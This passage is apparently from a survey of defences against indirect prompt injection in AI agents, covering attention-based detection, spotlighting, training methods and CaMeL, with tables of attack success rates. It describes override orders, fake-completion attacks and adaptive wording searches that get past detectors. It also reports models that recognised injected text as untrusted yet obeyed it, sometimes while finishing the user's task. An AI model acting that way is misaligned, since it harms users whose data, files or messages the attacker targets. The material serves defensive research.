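Instead of inspecting the document, a detector can inspect the model while it reads. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that an injection draws attention away from the user's request. A model has many attention heads, components that each give their own weights to the earlier tokens. The team took 30 ordinary sentences, added a simple order to ignore the previous instruction to a copy of each, and kept the heads whose attention to the request clearly fell. The focus score of a new document is the average over those heads:

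*F* = (1 / |*H*|) × Σ *A*ₕ(*u*)

Here *H* is the set of chosen heads and *A*ₕ(*u*) is the attention that head *h* gives to the user's request *u* just before the model starts its answer. If *F* falls below a threshold, the software rejects the document.

This method improved on earlier detectors by up to 10 percentage points on a standard measure of how well a score separates attacks from clean text, in tests on five open-weight models with up to nine billion parameters. In principle it should work in any language, since a Hungarian instruction that diverts the model should also divert its attention. An instruction that leaves the user's task in place may be harder to catch, because a model that writes a full summary and adds "heron" still has to attend to the request for a summary.

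The method did less well when Google DeepMind tested it against stronger attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran it on Gemma 2 9B, one of the models in the original study. At a threshold that flagged 10 per cent of clean emails, it caught 87 per cent of the attacks from one automated attacker and 69 per cent of those from another.

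A monitor could also read the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Madhusudhanan labelled 20 such texts from the tests in English, Tamil and Tanglish without seeing the final answers. The model wrote that it would ignore the injected instruction in all 17 cases where it then answered correctly, and that it would follow it in all three where the attack succeeded. In two of those three, the model had correctly identified the injected text as untrusted before deciding to obey it. The other four of the 24 attempts had no readable reasoning, and one of those attacks succeeded.

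### Marking outside text

Spotlighting changes how a document looks to the model so that every part shows its source. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions, each with an instruction to the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so the supplier's report might contain "Deliveries^in^March^were^late". Encoding converts the whole document into a code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

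The Microsoft team tested these defences on GPT models from 2023, using 1,000 documents that each contained an order to forget earlier instructions and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiting cut the attack success rate by about half, datamarking cut it from about 50 to 3 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

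The previous test used an undisguised instruction with no false completion signal. *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested spotlighting against fake completion attacks, on 2,000 questions that a model answers from a retrieved passage. Spotlighting made almost no difference. The attacks succeeded 75.3 per cent of the time on Llama 3 8B without it and 74.5 per cent with it, and every time on Qwen2 7B either way. These are small models, and spotlighting relies on the model understanding what the marks mean. On Qwen2 it didn't stop plain injections either, so the results don't show that false completion signals are especially good at defeating it.

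Datamarking depends on the spaces between words. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't normally use them, so an instruction in one of these languages could contain hardly any marks. A developer could insert marks at fixed intervals instead. Encoding can be applied to text in any language, but the model then has to decode that language reliably.

### Using a fake answer as a defence

Chen, Li and colleagues also proposed turning the attacker's technique around. The defender adds a fake answer after the document and then repeats the user's request. In symbols, the model receives

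*u* ⊕ *D* ⊕ *i* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *u*

where *r* is now the defender's fake answer. If the model accepts it, the request for "heron" counts as done and the summary is the open task. In a stronger version, the defender writes the fake answer as a real assistant turn in the conversation. The supposed assistant reports a possible injection and asks which instruction to trust, and a supposed user turn then confirms the original request.

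A simpler existing defence repeats the request after the document but adds no fake answer. The table compares attack success rates for the two defences on the same 2,000 questions, to show what the false completion signal adds.

| Model and attack | No defence | Request repeated | Fake answer, then request | Version with real turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, plain | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
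| Llama 3 8B, false completion signal | 75.3% | 7.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2 7B, plain | 92.5% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2 7B, false completion signal | 100.0% | 34.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Repeating the request stopped most of the attacks, and adding the fake answer stopped nearly all the rest. Replacing the fake answer with an order to ignore all previous instructions also kept attack success rates below 1 per cent in these four cases. A clear break before the repeated request may be enough.

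The attacks in these tests did not take the defence into account. An attacker who expects a repeated request can warn the model about it in advance, and in *TopicAttack* one such closing reminder restored much of the success that attacks had lost to the defence. The defence is mainly of historical interest, both because of this weakness and because it predates the current models. It does support the idea that models treat the last unanswered request as the one to answer, whoever wrote it.

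### Training a preference for the user's instruction

SecAlign trains a model to prefer the user's instruction over an injected one. Each training example contains a user's instruction, a document with an injected instruction, and an answer to each instruction. Training raises the probability of the answer to the user's instruction relative to the answer to the injected one. According to *SecAlign* (2024), a program can create these examples by joining existing texts, so nobody has to judge them by hand.

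About 90 per cent of the training examples use a plain injection and 10 per cent use a fake completion attack, with hundreds of different labels for the fake turns. The version in *TopicAttack* left out the fake answers, so its results don't show how well a model trained with the original method resists a gradual change of topic.

*May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper on attacking such defences, reports that SecAlign cut the success rate of manually written attacks to nearly zero. It also explains that software strips the model's real role markers from documents before the model reads them, so an outsider's fake turns can only resemble real ones. None of these results covers injected instructions in other languages, and training on English examples may carry over poorly to them.

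Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on a wider range of attacks. They used automated attackers to generate thousands of successful injections, inserted them into simulated conversations with many different tools, and trained the model on answers that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection. They report that this made the model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, but they don't consider it sufficient on its own.

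### Keeping the document away from the plan

All the defences described so far need a model to recognise or resist the injected instruction. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), instead prevents the document from influencing which actions the agent plans. One model receives only the manager's request and writes a short program to find the supplier's report, summarise it and show the summary. A second model reads the report but has no tools and can only return values, such as the summary, to the program. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks every tool call against rules. A rule might forbid sending text from a private file to an outside address.

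Suppose the report contains an instruction to forward it to a stranger. The model wrote the program without access to the report, and the program has no step that sends an email. The protection doesn't depend on detecting the instruction, so it works the same whether the instruction is in Hungarian, on page 150 or after a fake summary.

The request for "heron" could still succeed. The second model has to read the report to summarise it and may follow the request, and the program then shows the manager the summary as planned. The software also can't check whether the delivery figures are true. False content can change what the agent does if the plan depends on that content. For example, if the plan is to merge a change once a test log shows no failures, a forged log in a project file could still get the change merged without breaking any rule. A stricter program would accept only a log returned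 by the test tool itself.

Some requests don't fit this design well. If the manager says "do what the supplier asks in this report", the steps have to come from the report. If she asks the agent to reply to the address in it, either a rule has to allow an address that an outsider chose, or the software has to ask her to confirm.

Shi and colleagues tested a lighter defence that also leaves out the document. A separate model receives the user's request and the agent's response, but not the retrieved text, and judges whether the response is plausible for that request. Injected text therefore can't influence the judge directly. The check works well when the attacker wants something conspicuous, such as sending a passport number when the user asked for a summary of a meeting invitation. It would probably miss a less conspicuous injection, such as one that makes the summary mention a heron.

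### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attacks can get past published defences. Chen, Zhang and colleagues cite that work and write that robustness to fixed attack strings does not mean robustness to an adaptive attacker. Earlier in 2025, Shi and colleagues had compared fixed and adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attacker's goal was to make the model write the user's passport number into a calendar event. The researchers used three automated methods to search for a wording that would do this, either against the unprotected model or against the defended one. The table gives the highest success rate among the three methods.

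| Defence | Attack developed without the defence | Attack developed against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Another model rewords the document | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| A model checks its own response for signs of an attack | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Warning about private data after the document | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Check of the response against the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

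Spotlighting looks much better when tested only against weaker attackers. Against one of the three methods, an attack developed without the defence succeeded 18 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for one developed against it. The warning, an instruction not to reveal private information, worked well partly because it matched this attacker's exact goal. It would not help against "heron" and could stop a user from sharing her own details on purpose.

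Adaptive attacks did not always succeed more often than attacks developed without the defence. Against a classifier that compared the document with the response, the highest success rate was 15 per cent for adaptive attacks and 68 per cent for the others. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the program searching for attacks poor feedback without making the model safer. A low success rate for adaptive attacks can therefore mean that the search failed to find attacks that would work.

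Small changes to the wording of an injected instruction can make it work more often. The team began with an instruction that worked on 4 per cent of test prompts, then changed capital letters and removed vowels at random, keeping the best version each time. After 100 rounds, the best version worked on 32 per cent.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar search on newer models. For each of 1,024 tasks, a program first tried the benchmark's injection, then used the agent's response to revise the injection's wording, format or position, for up to 64 attempts. An attack counted as successful only if it achieved the attacker's whole goal. Some goals involved changing only the agent's answer, while others required the agent to change files, messages or settings.

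| Model | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Answer-only goals | Goals that change files, messages or settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The attacking program had far more information than the supplier would have, because it could test each version on the same agent and page and see which parts of the goal were still missing. The paper doesn't report how often the successful versions switched language, blended into the page or used a false completion signal, so the rates can't be broken down by technique.

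The team repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard screening each page. The detector blocked 94.5 per cent of the pages with the original injections. Attacks still succeeded on 60 per cent of tasks within eight attempts and 84 per cent within 64, compared with 79 and 94 per cent without the detector. In nearly all the successful cases, the search had found a version of the injection that the detector let through. The detector mainly slowed attacks, which helps when each attempt uses the attacker's resources or may alert somebody.

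In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed files, messages or settings, the protected agent also completed the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

### Current models as detectors and as agents

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also gave 15 models the benchmark's pages as part of a user's task, without adapting the injections. The models followed the injection in 11,035 cases, at least 8 per cent of the total. In 74 per cent of those cases, the same model had correctly flagged the page when asked only whether it contained an injection. The table shows how often each model both flagged a page and followed its injection.

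| Model | Flagged the injection but also followed it |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 6.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.7% |

These figures use a very broad definition of following an injection. The judging model counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including an attempted tool call that could not have worked, or a tone or language that only the injection had requested. The user's message also instructed the agent to complete everything that needed doing, which a model could take to include instructions on the page. Models were asked about injections in a separate test with its own prompt, so a model that flagged a page there had no such reminder when it carried out the task.

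The definition of a successful attack can reverse a comparison between models. Sonnet 5 flagged and followed ten times as many injections as GPT-5.5 by this measure, but when an adaptive attacker had to achieve its whole goal, attacks succeeded less than half as often on Sonnet 5 as on GPT-5.5. Sonnet 5 may often make small concessions to an injected instruction but rarely carry it out in full. The two tests also used different prompts and tools, so the models' rankings may partly reflect those differences. The adaptive test did not include GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, so Astra's low figure reflects only injections written for other systems.
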